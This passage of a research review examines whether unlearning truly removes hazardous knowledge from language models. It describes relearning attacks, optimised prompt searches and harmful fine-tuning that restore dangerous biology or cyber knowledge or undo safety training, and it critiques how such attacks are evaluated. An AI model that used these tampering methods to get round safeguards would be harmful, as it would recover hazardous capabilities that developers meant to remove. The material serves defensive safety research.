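| Learning rate 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
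| SGD optimizer | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Adafactor optimizer | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
| Adagrad optimizer | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| Retain text only | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forget text only | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Five epochs | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| Ten epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Chen and colleagues point out that many of these attacks show nothing about robustness. No model recovered anything with the SGD optimizer, RMU included, and the attack ruined every model with Adafactor. They count a setting as informative only if at least one method's extraction strength rises by 0.10 or more, which leaves eight of the 18 different settings. FRP scored lowest of the three unlearning methods in all eight.

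Other studies would benefit from adopting this rule. A defence can look robust against a long list of attacks even if half of them would have failed against any defence. TAR's 26 settings also include some that the weaker methods survived, and TAR's results in those settings are not evidence in its favour.

All eight informative attacks trained on the forgotten text, so their gains must be compared with those of the never-taught model. After ten epochs, the never-taught model had gained 0.305 and FRP 0.690. Dividing the first gain by the second, as Dorna and colleagues do, gives FRP a relearning ratio of 0.44, compared with 0.41 for NPO. By this measure, FRP's weights still held a good deal of information about the authors, and FRP was hardly better than NPO over a long attack.

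FRP's advantage also depends on which NPO model it is compared with. In the main results, the same one-epoch attack brought NPO to 0.396 and FRP to 0.121. Most of that gap disappeared in the table above, where the same researchers used a different NPO model. That model reached only 0.137, and its utility after the attack was 0.576, compared with 0.484 for FRP. The researchers took the baselines' settings largely from a software package's defaults, but they swept RMU's coefficient c in a separate comparison. There, FRP regained about a fifth to a half as much as RMU at similar utility.

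FRP left too much hazardous knowledge in the model to count as removal. Chen and colleagues used it to try to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion weights. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to 42.9% and stayed at 41.7% after training on retain text. The forgetting lasted, but the model still scored about halfway between guessing and its original accuracy, and its MMLU score had dropped by 12 points.

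Yin and colleagues look instead at how far the right answer is from winning. They define a margin:

margin = log(probability of the right token) − log(probability of the likeliest wrong token)

Suppose an unlearned model gives the right word a probability of 10% and the best wrong word 20%. Its margin is −0.7. A never-taught model might give the right word 0.1% and some wrong word 50%, a margin of −6.2. Both models answer wrongly, but a small change is enough to make the first one answer correctly. Across fourteen methods and three model sizes, the unlearned model's margin ended above the never-taught model's in 41 of 42 cases. For some methods, this happens because the push against an answer fades as its probability falls, which is also what made NPO stable.

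Their remedy, Margin Calibration, is a short round of extra training for a model that has already unlearned. It adds a loss whose gradient stays near full strength until the margin falls to the never-taught model's level. A second term limits how much the model's answers to general instructions can change. With one fixed configuration, Margin Calibration lowered the average ROUGE-L after the 20-example attack from 0.41 to 0.18 and improved on all fourteen methods. In wider tests, it improved on the starting model in all 97 combinations of method, model and task.

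Making the models resist relearning greatly reduced their utility on TOFU, where the average score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 and RMU's fell to zero. MMLU scores fell much less in the larger models, so the damage is mainly to questions close to the forgotten ones. The main version of the method also needs a model that was never taught the material to be forgotten. A variant without one resisted the attack almost as well, but its utility was even lower, at 0.07.

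Margin Calibration also overshoots badly. The average margin ended about 31 below the never-taught model's, which makes the right word, relative to its best rival, trillions of times less likely than in that model. Yin and colleagues found that statistical tests could often identify the forgotten text by these unnaturally low probabilities. A method can therefore withstand relearning and still fail Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, because the weights would still depend on the right answer. An inspector could guess it by looking for the option the model rates least likely.

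### A result close to guessing

Xiao and colleagues pose the strongest challenge to the verdict, because they used Deeb and Roger's own attack, RTT, and kept utility almost intact. They measured the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on forget text and found that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation, while many minor ones account for a little each. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change along minor directions.

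In a simplified mathematical model, they derive

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k × variance × number of attack steps)

where k is a constant. If k × variance is 0.1 for a dominant direction, 50 steps reverse 99% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 50 steps reverse about 5%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so training has to rely on the minor ones. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers until they are perpendicular to the original outputs. They also combined it with CIR, which Sondej and Yang introduced in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (2025). CIR also removes dominant directions, but from each weight update instead of from the activations used to compute the loss.

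The accuracy columns show results on V, the facts the attacker did not train on. The first row shows the original model without an attack, and the other rows show results after RTT.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% | 45.5–56.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% | 46.5–52.0% |
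| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% | 58.7–61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% | 60.3–61.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% | 64.6–65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% | 63.8–64.7% |

MCU by itself usually helped by less than four points. CIR produced most of the improvement, and adding MCU took off another three to nine points. With all three techniques together, biology accuracy ended 1.4 points above guessing, while MMLU dropped by less than a point. None of the earlier negative studies found a comparable result for a method that preserved utility. The choice of directions also mattered. When Xiao and colleagues removed random or middling directions instead of the dominant ones, the results were about the same as with CIR alone.

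However, the test sets are small, with fewer than 157 questions on each of the two hazardous subjects, so chance could move these scores by three or four points. The results also depend on the number of directions removed. On biology, removing two instead of eight raised accuracy after the attack from 26.4% to 36.7%, which is worse than leaving MCU out. And the RMU baseline here lost between 8 and 20 points on MMLU, while Li and colleagues lost one with a different model, so the comparison with RMU may overstate the new methods' advantage.

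Given this formula, the obvious next attack is to train for longer. In the example above, restoring the minor direction takes 100 times as many steps, but 5,000 steps would restore 99% of it. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited training would fail, because the updates along minor directions cancel out across examples. If they are right, accuracy on V should level off well below its original value however long the attack lasts, whereas it should keep climbing if recovery is merely slow.

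### Who has tested what

The table lists second-party tests among the studies covered here. An entry of "none here" doesn't rule out tests published elsewhere.

| Method | Second-party tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise (2024) | Deeb and Roger; Tamirisa and colleagues; Qi and colleagues | Attacks recovered the knowledge or the harmful behaviour |
| TAR (2024) | Qi and colleagues; Che and colleagues; Rosati, Zeng and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues | Less robust than first reported, with heavy damage to utility |
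| Sharpness-aware unlearning (2025) | Xiao and colleagues; Yin and colleagues; Rosati, Zeng and colleagues | Small or inconsistent gains |
| JensUn (2025) | Yin and colleagues | Unclear, since the model had barely unlearned |
| CIR (2025) | Xiao and colleagues | Large gains |
| FRP (2026) | None here | — |
| Margin Calibration (2026) | None here | — |
| MCU (2026) | None here | — |

The three methods from 2026 are thus in the same position as RepNoise and TAR before other people attacked them, when the inventors' results for those two were also impressive. CIR is in a better position because the people who found it effective had not invented it, though they had an interest in its success because their best results depend on it. An independent group could settle much of the question by running RTT for longer, at more learning rates and with more questions, on the combination of MLP Breaking,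 CIR and MCU.

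## Can a heavily tuned attack create the knowledge it claims to recover?

A relearning attack is a form of training, so it may teach the model the knowledge it seems to recover. This risk grows as the attacker tries more settings, because any of them might raise the score for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argue that common attacks add information to the model and that results depend on the test's format. They conclude that the usual evidence can both overstate and understate how well unlearning worked, but they don't claim that unlearning removes knowledge.

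### Better scores on authors the model never met

In their first experiment, Feng and colleagues generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, ten per author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small open model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. Its pretraining data can't have included anything about these authors, yet its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly.

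An unlearned model would presumably gain in the same way, and a researcher who didn't know this would count the gain as recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the benchmark. A model might learn, for instance, that the right option tends to be the longest, or that an author from Seoul probably has a Korean name. (The gain shows leakage between authors only if all ten questions about an author fell on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model could have learned about an author from one question and used it in another.)

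Researchers can guard against this with three controls. They can choose independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did for RTT. They can run the same attack on the original model, which gives a ceiling, the score the attack produces when all the knowledge is there. And they can run it on a never-taught model, which gives a floor, the score it produces when none of the knowledge is there. With both limits, the share of the knowledge that came back is

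share recovered = (attacked unlearned model − attacked never-taught model) / (attacked original − attacked never-taught model)

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate divides the unlearned model's score after the attack by the original model's. If the unlearned model scores 70% and the original 80%, the recovery rate is 88%. But a model that was never taught the knowledge may also score well after the same attack. Subtracting its score from both gives the share of knowledge recovered, which is 80% if the never-taught model scores 31%, 71% if it scores 46%, and 50% if it scores 60%. The same recovery rate can therefore correspond to very different shares, and most studies never measured the never-taught model's score.

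Deeb and Roger measured this for their made-up birthdays and got at most 31.2%. Feng and colleagues in effect ran the same control on TOFU and found that training on some questions helps with others. The objection is therefore much stronger against attacks on TOFU that lack a never-taught model than against RTT.

Another of Deeb and Roger's results suggests that RTT doesn't create knowledge. They fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was high after RMU, but it stayed below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100% after the attack, guessing alone would produce a rate of 25%. The sweep that recovered real facts almost completely therefore recovered very little in these two cases, even with just as many settings to choose from.

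### The best of 36 readings

Luck also inflates the best score in a large search, and for RTT the size of the effect is easy to estimate. Deeb and Roger took the best of 36 readings on two splits of 157 four-choice questions. If a model knows nothing, its score on 314 questions has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 314) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The highest of 36 independent readings lies, on average, about 2.1 standard errors above the true value. That makes the inflation

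2.1 × 2.4 ≈ 5 percentage points

and a model that only guesses would appear to score about 30%.

The readings are not independent, though, because all of them use the same questions and the six epochs of a run are stages of the same training. If the epochs of each run gave identical answers, there would be only six separate readings, one per learning rate, and the inflation would be about three points. The inflation also depends on whether Deeb and Roger took the maximum over epochs before or after averaging over the two splits, which they do not report. If they picked the best epoch separately for each split, the inflation with independent readings would be a little over six points.

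So luck could account for most or all of the never-taught model's 31.2%, which is six points above guessing. That score is not evidence that RTT taught the model anything about the birthdays.

The main recoveries are far larger than this five-point inflation. For the birthdays that Deeb and Roger had deliberately hidden, the gain was 48 points. Luck hardly changes the recovery rate either, since it inflates the original model's score too. If it had added five points to both scores in the example above, the true figures would be 65% and 75%, and the recovery rate would fall from 88% to 87%. The selection effect matters mainly for results close to guessing, where five points can be mistaken for a trace of hidden knowledge.

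### Models that never read the biology

Birthdays are an easy case, since anyone can build a model that has never seen a made-up one. For knowledge from original training, the control requires training a second model from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*. (Three of the researchers also worked on the paper by Feng and colleagues.)

They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They used unfiltered text for one model. For the most strictly filtered one, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 connected with dangerous biology, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They wanted to know whether filtering the training data protects a model better than adding safeguards later, but the filtered models also serve as never-taught models for WMDP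 biology.

The most useful comparison comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models on harmless text from Wikipedia. This quickly undid circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. If the Wikipedia training had taught virology, or merely better exam technique, the filtered models should have improved too. The knowledge that returned in the circuit-breaking model must therefore have been in its weights already. The result also supports Doshi and Stickland's reading of their own attack with ordinary web text.

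O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on dangerous material, making two passes over the WMDP forget texts, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. If it is hard to teach a filtered model this material in 10,000 steps, the 50 or fewer steps that Che and colleagues used are unlikely to have taught their unlearned models the knowledge they recovered.

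This second comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Wikipedia, because the filter removed a lot of related biology along with the dangerous facts. A model with less background probably learns more slowly from technical papers. A model that had truly lost the dangerous facts but kept the related biology might therefore relearn those facts faster than a filtered model.

The filtered models scored about 40% on WMDP biology, well above the 25% expected from guessing, while the unfiltered model scored 53%. The filtered models did better than guessing partly because filters miss some documents, but also because many of the questions give the answer away. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options, without the questions. When O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had answered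 correctly in this way, the filtered models fell to about 34% and the unfiltered one to 43%.

A never-taught model may thus score 40% on this exam before any attack, while many unlearned models score below 30%. The first ten points that an attack recovers may be no more than restored exam technique. With the floor at 40% instead of 25%, some of the results of Łucki and colleagues look weaker. After training on ten retain-set examples, the RMU version of Zephyr had 93% of the original's margin over guessing, and it still has 89% of the margin over the higher floor. But for the NPO version under the optimised prompt, the share falls from 53% to 25%. (The 40% comes from different and weaker models, so the right floor for Zephyr may be higher still.)

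O'Brien and colleagues found two interventions that raised the scores of models that had never been taught the material, though either could hardly have taught them the answers. The first was an attack on the activations, optimised on 32 questions. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The second was training on deliberately false biology, which often raised scores even though the researchers had hoped it would make the models more ignorant. They suspect that both interventions made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the exam.

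These cases are the best support for Feng and colleagues in this work because they involve the same exam that most of the negative studies used. Practice alone seems to matter much less. When O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, scores on the questions without obvious shortcuts rose only about two points. But those models had already seen a lot of similar material, and a model with less practice might gain more.

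### What a hundred tokens can carry

Attacks through the prompt might seem safe from this objection, since they leave the weights alone. Feng and colleagues disagree. The prompt that Łucki and colleagues optimised against RMU was about 100 tokens long, and each token came from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000. They compare the information that such a prompt can hold with the information needed to answer 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions:

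capacity = 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

need = 1,300 × log₂(4) × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

On this estimate, the prompt could have contained the answers instead of bringing them out of the model.

The prompt needs to hold less information than claimed, because a model gets some answers right by guessing. Given the answers to 40% of the questions, it would guess a quarter of the rest correctly and reach 55% overall. Storing those answers takes only 1,040 bits, so the prompt had more than enough room.

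But a prompt large enough to hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues fitted the prompt on six four-choice questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Anything more had to come from the original model. The search pushed the unlearned model's outputs and activations on those questions towards the original's. That provided far more than 12 bits, but only about those six questions, not the other 1,267. To supply the other answers, the prompt would have had to store hundreds of facts that the search didn't reward, in a code that nobody had trained the unlearned model to decode. It seems much more likely that the prompt kept RMU from disrupting the activations, which is what Łucki and colleagues had designed it to do.

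Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained a copy of Llama 3.2, with one billion weights, on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted. They used seven questions to optimise a prompt on this copy, then placed the prompt before every question when testing the ordinary model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, and they conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge.

The rise is real, but other explanations fit it equally well. The ordinary model had never unlearned anything, so it may have known more biology than its score of 39.9% suggested, and a well-chosen prompt may have helped it answer. It may also have started to use shortcuts in the exam, where always picking the longest option scores 46%. The overfitted copy knew all the answers, but the search used it on only seven questions, so the other answers again had little opportunity to get into the prompt.

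Running the same search on a model that was never taught the knowledge would distinguish between these explanations. If the score still rose by 14 points on questions without shortcuts, injection would be the likely cause. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test, using a different automated prompt search on their filtered models. They describe the models as robust to it, especially when the models couldn't see the answer choices. They also showed that injection can succeed, since the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer. However, each question needed its own passage, written in plain English.

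For future studies, Feng and colleagues recommend an "injection budget", a stated limit on how much information the attacker may add. They also propose a test that measures how little added text it takes to make a model write a given answer:

compression ratio = length of the answer / length of the shortest text that produces it

A high ratio suggests that the answer came from the model, because the added text was too short to contain it. On 100 of the WMDP biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr, 1.58 for the NPO version and 1.25 for the RMU version. Unlearning made the answers harder to extract, but the added text was still typically shorter than the answer. The critics' own test therefore also suggests that some knowledge remained, but it doesn't prove this, because English is predictable and an optimised string of four tokens can carry more information than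 a five-token answer.

### Matching formats and shared sentence structure

In their remaining experiment, Feng and colleagues varied the format of the relearning data. They took one model that had unlearned WMDP biology from multiple-choice questions, using NPO, and another that had unlearned it from ordinary text, using RMU. They trained each on retain-set material in both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when its format matched that of the unlearning. They infer that an evaluator may need to know how the developer unlearned the material. Łucki and colleagues had that knowledge and attacked RMU with ordinary text and NPO with multiple-choice questions.

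An attack's success can depend on the format of its training data, which is a good reason to distrust failed attacks, since they may only have used the wrong format. This dependence is a poor reason to distrust successful attacks, because if two sets of training data convey the same facts and only one brings the knowledge back, the facts in the data can't explain the difference.

With the optimised prompt, the RMU model's score depended on the test format. It scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the letter it rated most likely, but 26.3% when they judged what it wrote. They argue that the attack may have improved only the choice of letters. Alternatively, the model may have regained the knowledge but not the ability to write about it. Łucki and colleagues similarly found that the attacked model could hold a conversation again but often gave wrong answers. For this attack, the letter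 score alone is weak evidence of usable knowledge.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, help explain why matching formats work so well. They study attacks that train on harmless text that doesn't state the forgotten answers. BLUR, an earlier benchmark paper, had concluded that such text works better the closer its topic is to the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so one pass over a larger set meant more updates to the weights. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and reported the result at the best step, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

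In their main experiment, they made a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights forget ten of TOFU's authors, using gradient ascent, NPO and a third method called SCRUB. They then tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of training data:

- Questions on the same topic asked about other details of the forgotten authors, such as where they were born.
- Questions with the same structure asked for the full names of other authors, whom the model had not unlearned.

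They counted a success only if the model wrote the complete name. With all three methods, training on questions with the same structure recovered more names than training on questions on the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the same-structure questions brought names back within a few updates, while the same-topic questions recovered none even after many.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the attack supplies the knowledge. Learning one author's name doesn't reveal another's, and exam shortcuts don't help a model write out a full name. The less effective data, unlike the more effective data, did contain the answers. For example, one of the questions on the same topic asks in which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, which includes a name the model was supposed to have forgotten.

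Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is ...") and a keyword, the name itself. They compare how badly the model predicts the two parts:

loss ratio = average loss on the template / average loss on the keyword

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the training in this case mostly suppressed the standard phrasing and left the names relatively untouched. Questions with the same structure restore the phrasing, and the model then produces the name.

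Sentence structure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. RTT recovered most of the knowledge even though its questions had a different format from the unlearning text. Yoon and colleagues' main measure of similarity is also crude, because it counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, the Latin filler (0.182) is closer to the Harry Potter questions than general text about wizards is (0.177), but a gap this small is weak evidence about syntax.

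If the standard phrasing is the weak point, developers can vary it. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, and kept the unlearning method and the attack the same. With gradient ascent, the loss ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the attack brought back none of the names. Utility also improved, with the average score on the retained authors rising from 0.16 to 0.31.

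The wording is therefore another setting that a developer can tune, and few of the negative studies varied it. But Yoon and colleagues attacked the new model with questions in the old wording. By their own measure, the similarity between the attack and the forget questions had dropped from 0.45 to 0.22, about the level of the same-topic questions, which were already the weaker attack. An attacker who also reworded the training questions might still recover the names.

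## Do the results hold for larger models?

Nearly every relearning attack described so far used a model with eight billion weights or fewer. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which also studies whether forgotten knowledge returns, used models with six and eight billion weights. The largest exception is the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 that Chen and colleagues pruned, and the attack they report on it used only retain text. The leading systems are far larger, though their developers seldom publish exact sizes. A short search found no relearning attack on an unlearned model with more than 30 billion weights.

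The negative finding could therefore apply only to small models. One plausible reason is that a small model has to store its facts in overlapping sets of weights, so a change that erases one fact disturbs others. A larger model has more room to store facts separately, so a developer might be able to erase one without disturbing the others.

But a larger model also has room to store the same fact several times, perhaps once as the answer to a question and once as part of a life story. Suppose an unlearning method erases each copy with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n copies survives is

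1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 10% for one copy, 27% for three and 65% for ten. The model might pass every test the developer runs, while an attacker needs only one surviving copy.

Both effects could occur in the same model, making the knowledge easy to unlearn without damaging the model but also easy to restore. Studies of model size tend not to distinguish between how easily a model stops showing the knowledge, how much utility it keeps, and how easily the knowledge returns. Only the last bears directly on whether unlearning removes any knowledge.

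### Facts that survive in biographies

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights. The training text contained 10,000 made-up biographies, with each person's birthday, university, employer and other details, as well as questions and answers about half of the people. The models learned from these questions and answers how to answer questions in general, and by the end of training they scored about 80% on questions about the other half, who appeared only in biographies.

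The researchers then unlearned one kind of fact at a time, such as employers, using only questions and answers. Afterwards they tested each model by asking it the question and, separately, by giving it the beginning of a biography and letting it fill in the employer.

With gradient ascent and a retain term, the gap between the two tests widened as the models grew. Larger models became worse at answering the questions but kept more of the same facts in the biographies. SimNPO produced a similar pattern. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that completely erasing information gets harder as models grow.

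This is good evidence of suppression, because nobody trained the models further after unlearning, so the test can't have taught them the facts. It is weaker evidence that knowledge is harder to remove from larger models. The forget set contained only questions, and a larger model may simply be better at learning exactly what it is trained to do, which here was to stop answering questions. Yoon and colleagues found that forgetting lasted better when the forget set's wording varied, so adding biographies to the forget set might have closed some of the gap. The eight-billion-weight models in the main negative studies were also about 38 times as large as the largest of these four, so a trend among the four may not continue to that size.

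The same experiment tested how much repetition matters. The training text included one group of people ten times as often as the others, with the wording of their biographies varied. In the smallest model, unlearning pushed the question score below 20% for frequent and rare people alike, but the biography score stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent ones. Frequent facts were harder to unlearn at every size, with both gradient ascent and SimNPO. (Training the model to say "I don't know" was the exception, because it left the biographies almost untouched in both groups.)

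To see whether this holds for real facts, Krishnan and colleagues tested OLMo, a model with seven billion weights whose training data is public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital, or a book and its author, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that data, and did the same for a mixed set of questions from Wikipedia. Then they unlearned either 100 frequent facts or 100 rare ones, where the frequent facts had appeared at least 100 times as often. For the same loss of utility, the model forgot the rare facts more thoroughly. Even where it stopped answering questions about the frequent facts, it could still classify proposed answers as true or false, with at least 99% of its original score on that test.

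Developers often train larger models on more text, so a given fact may appear many more times in a larger model's training text. The effect of this frequency could easily be mistaken for an effect of size. In the biography experiment, all four models learned from the same text, so frequency can't explain why the gap between questions and biographies widened.

### Opposite conclusions from the same family of models

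Two studies compared unlearning across sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that unlearning was harder in larger models. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, found that models of different sizes forgot roughly equally well.

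Zaradoukas and colleagues introduced a method called PURGE and applied it to models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The model answers questions about a famous person, and training rewards each answer that avoids a list of words associated with that person. Afterwards, larger models scored higher on all three tests of the knowledge that training was meant to remove. The tests used fill-in-the-blank, ordinary and adversarial questions. Models of all three sizes kept their utility. The researchers infer that larger models "retain unwanted information more stubbornly".

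But their comparison shows only scores after unlearning, and larger models usually know more about famous people to begin with. Suppose a small model starts at 25% and a large one at 50%, and both lose a fifth of their score. They end at 20% and 40%, so the larger model seems more resistant to unlearning although both lost the same share. PURGE's main results make this explanation plausible, because the method removes rather little knowledge, and a model's score after such mild unlearning depends mostly on what it knew before. On Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, PURGE lowered the score on ordinary questions only from 0.52 to 0.42, while NPO lowered it to 0.26.

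Di Gennaro and colleagues had more control over what the models knew because they fine-tuned them on TOFU's fictitious authors. They used models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and two unlearning methods, SimNPO and their own, margin self-correction (MASC). MASC lowers the probability of each token to be forgotten only while that token is clearly more probable than the model's most likely alternatives. Training stops once few enough tokens are still clearly more probable.

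Before unlearning, the largest model reproduced the authors' details about twice as well as the smallest, according to the curve the researchers fitted to their results. After unlearning, the difference had almost gone. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on questions about the forgotten authors, where a lower score means less of the correct wording remains. The scores in the second column were measured before the models had read about any of the authors. The other scores are calculated from the fitted curves, so they smooth over differences between individual models.

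| Model size | Score before being taught | Score after MASC | Score after SimNPO | Utility after MASC | Utility after SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1.5B | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 3B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 7B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Di Gennaro and colleagues read the flat scores as forgetting that doesn't depend on size. But compared with what each model scored before it was taught, the larger models forgot more completely. The largest model ended slightly below its starting score, while the smallest ended at nearly twice its own.

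The starting score is an imperfect floor, however, because a model that had learned only about the retained authors would also pick up the style of the answers, which should raise its score on the other authors. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained such a model using Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and it scored 0.40. The right floor for the small Qwen models is probably above 0.20, but it is unclear by how much.

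MASC's stopping rule is another reason for caution. If training stops at the same level of suppression for every model, similar forgetting scores are more or less expected, whatever the model's size. SimNPO has no such rule and its scores varied just as little with size, so its result is more informative.

Utility clearly rises with model size for both methods, but the scores measure the utility left after unlearning, not how much was lost. A larger model learns the retained authors better to begin with, so it could lose the same share of its utility as a small one and still score higher.

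The study includes no relearning attack, so these results don't show whether the larger models would relearn the unlearned material less easily. MASC may even be a poor candidate for lasting removal. In the main TOFU experiments, training stopped while the correct token could still rank clearly above the alternatives at up to 47.5% of positions. Yin and colleagues attributed the ease of relearning to narrow margins of this sort.

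There is little evidence on whether knowledge returns more easily in larger models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that one study using GCG, the automated search for a prompt, found larger models more vulnerable to having knowledge extracted. That would fit the idea of surviving copies, but prompt attacks have usually recovered much less than fine-tuning. *BLADE* made the right kind of comparison by running its relearning attack on models with one and three billion weights, but that range is too narrow to infer much from about models ten or a hundred times larger.

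### Tests at 32 billion weights and above

Li and colleagues applied unlearning to the chat version of Yi-34B, which has 34 billion weights. An early version of their paper, from March 2024, reports results for CUT, a forerunner of RMU. CUT pushes activations on hazardous text towards those of a model told to act as a novice.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, original | Zephyr-7B, after CUT | Yi-34B, original | Yi-34B, after CUT |
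|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

On biology, both models lost almost nine-tenths of their margin over guessing. The larger one lost more on general benchmarks. It dropped 3.9 points on MMLU, compared with 1.5 for the smaller one, and its loss on MT-Bench was about four times as large. This is evidence against the idea that facts are easier to isolate in larger models. But the two models come from different families, and Li and colleagues chose very different RMU settings for them, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effects of family and settings.

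Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether the unlearned model still had the knowledge. Linear probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also took one question on biology and one on cybersecurity, reworded them so that the original model refused to answer, and ran the GCG prompt search. The search got the answers out of the original model in fewer than 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours, the unlearned model still produced gibberish. They call this a signal of resilience.

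This is weak evidence. Zephyr also passed the probe test, but other attacks later restored nearly all of its RMU version's biology score. Two questions are also too few to establish much, and nobody had adapted the search to the defence, as Łucki and colleagues later did with considerable success.

Failed prompts can be misleading, because a model that withstands every prompt in a test may still recover its score after a little training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports this for a smaller model from the same family, a version of Yi with six billion weights, unlearned by gradient ascent. Prompts, jailbreaks, worked examples and rounding the weights all left its score on the forgotten material at practically zero, but a relearning attack raised it to 78.2, compared with 78.9 before unlearning. This doesn't show that Yi-34B still had its biology knowledge, because Yi-34B was unlearned with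 a different method and relearning can add knowledge as well as recover it.

The largest models fine-tuned in this group of studies had not undergone unlearning. Hossain and colleagues extended TamperBench, their test of whether safety training survives tampering, to Qwen3 with 32 billion weights and the chat version of Llama 3 with 70 billion. They tried 30 settings of a fine-tuning attack that used 64 harmful examples. On their scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness reached 0.86 for the larger Qwen3 and 0.81 for the version with eight billion weights. For Llama 3, it reached 0.93 at 70 billion and 0.83 at eight billion. A second attack, run only on Qwen3, gave 0.88 for the larger model and 0.89 for the smaller.

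Like TamperBench's other results, these come from tests of refusal, so they can't show whether unlearning would remove the knowledge. The higher scores also don't prove that the larger models were easier to attack, since the scale rewards specific and convincing answers, which larger models write better. But the results are evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can change how even a large model behaves. If 64 examples can undo the safety training of a model with 70 billion weights, a short relearning attack could plausibly undo its unlearning too, provided that the knowledge is still there.

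The missing experiment is feasible. RTT takes 12 training runs per model, or 24 with the original model included, and Hossain and colleagues had already run 30 trials on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. Finding good unlearning settings separately at each size would be harder, but settings carried over from a small model could make a large one seem either resistant to unlearning or damaged by it. It would also help to include a model that was never taught the information. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so faster relearning at 70 billion weights might mean only that the model learns faster in general.

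## Do the results hold outside biology questions and trivia?

The studies also cover a narrow range of material. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 papers on unlearning in language models and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. If some kinds of knowledge are easier to remove than others, a conclusion based on a few benchmarks may be wrong for other kinds. Each kind of material in the negative studies has some feature that could bias the result.

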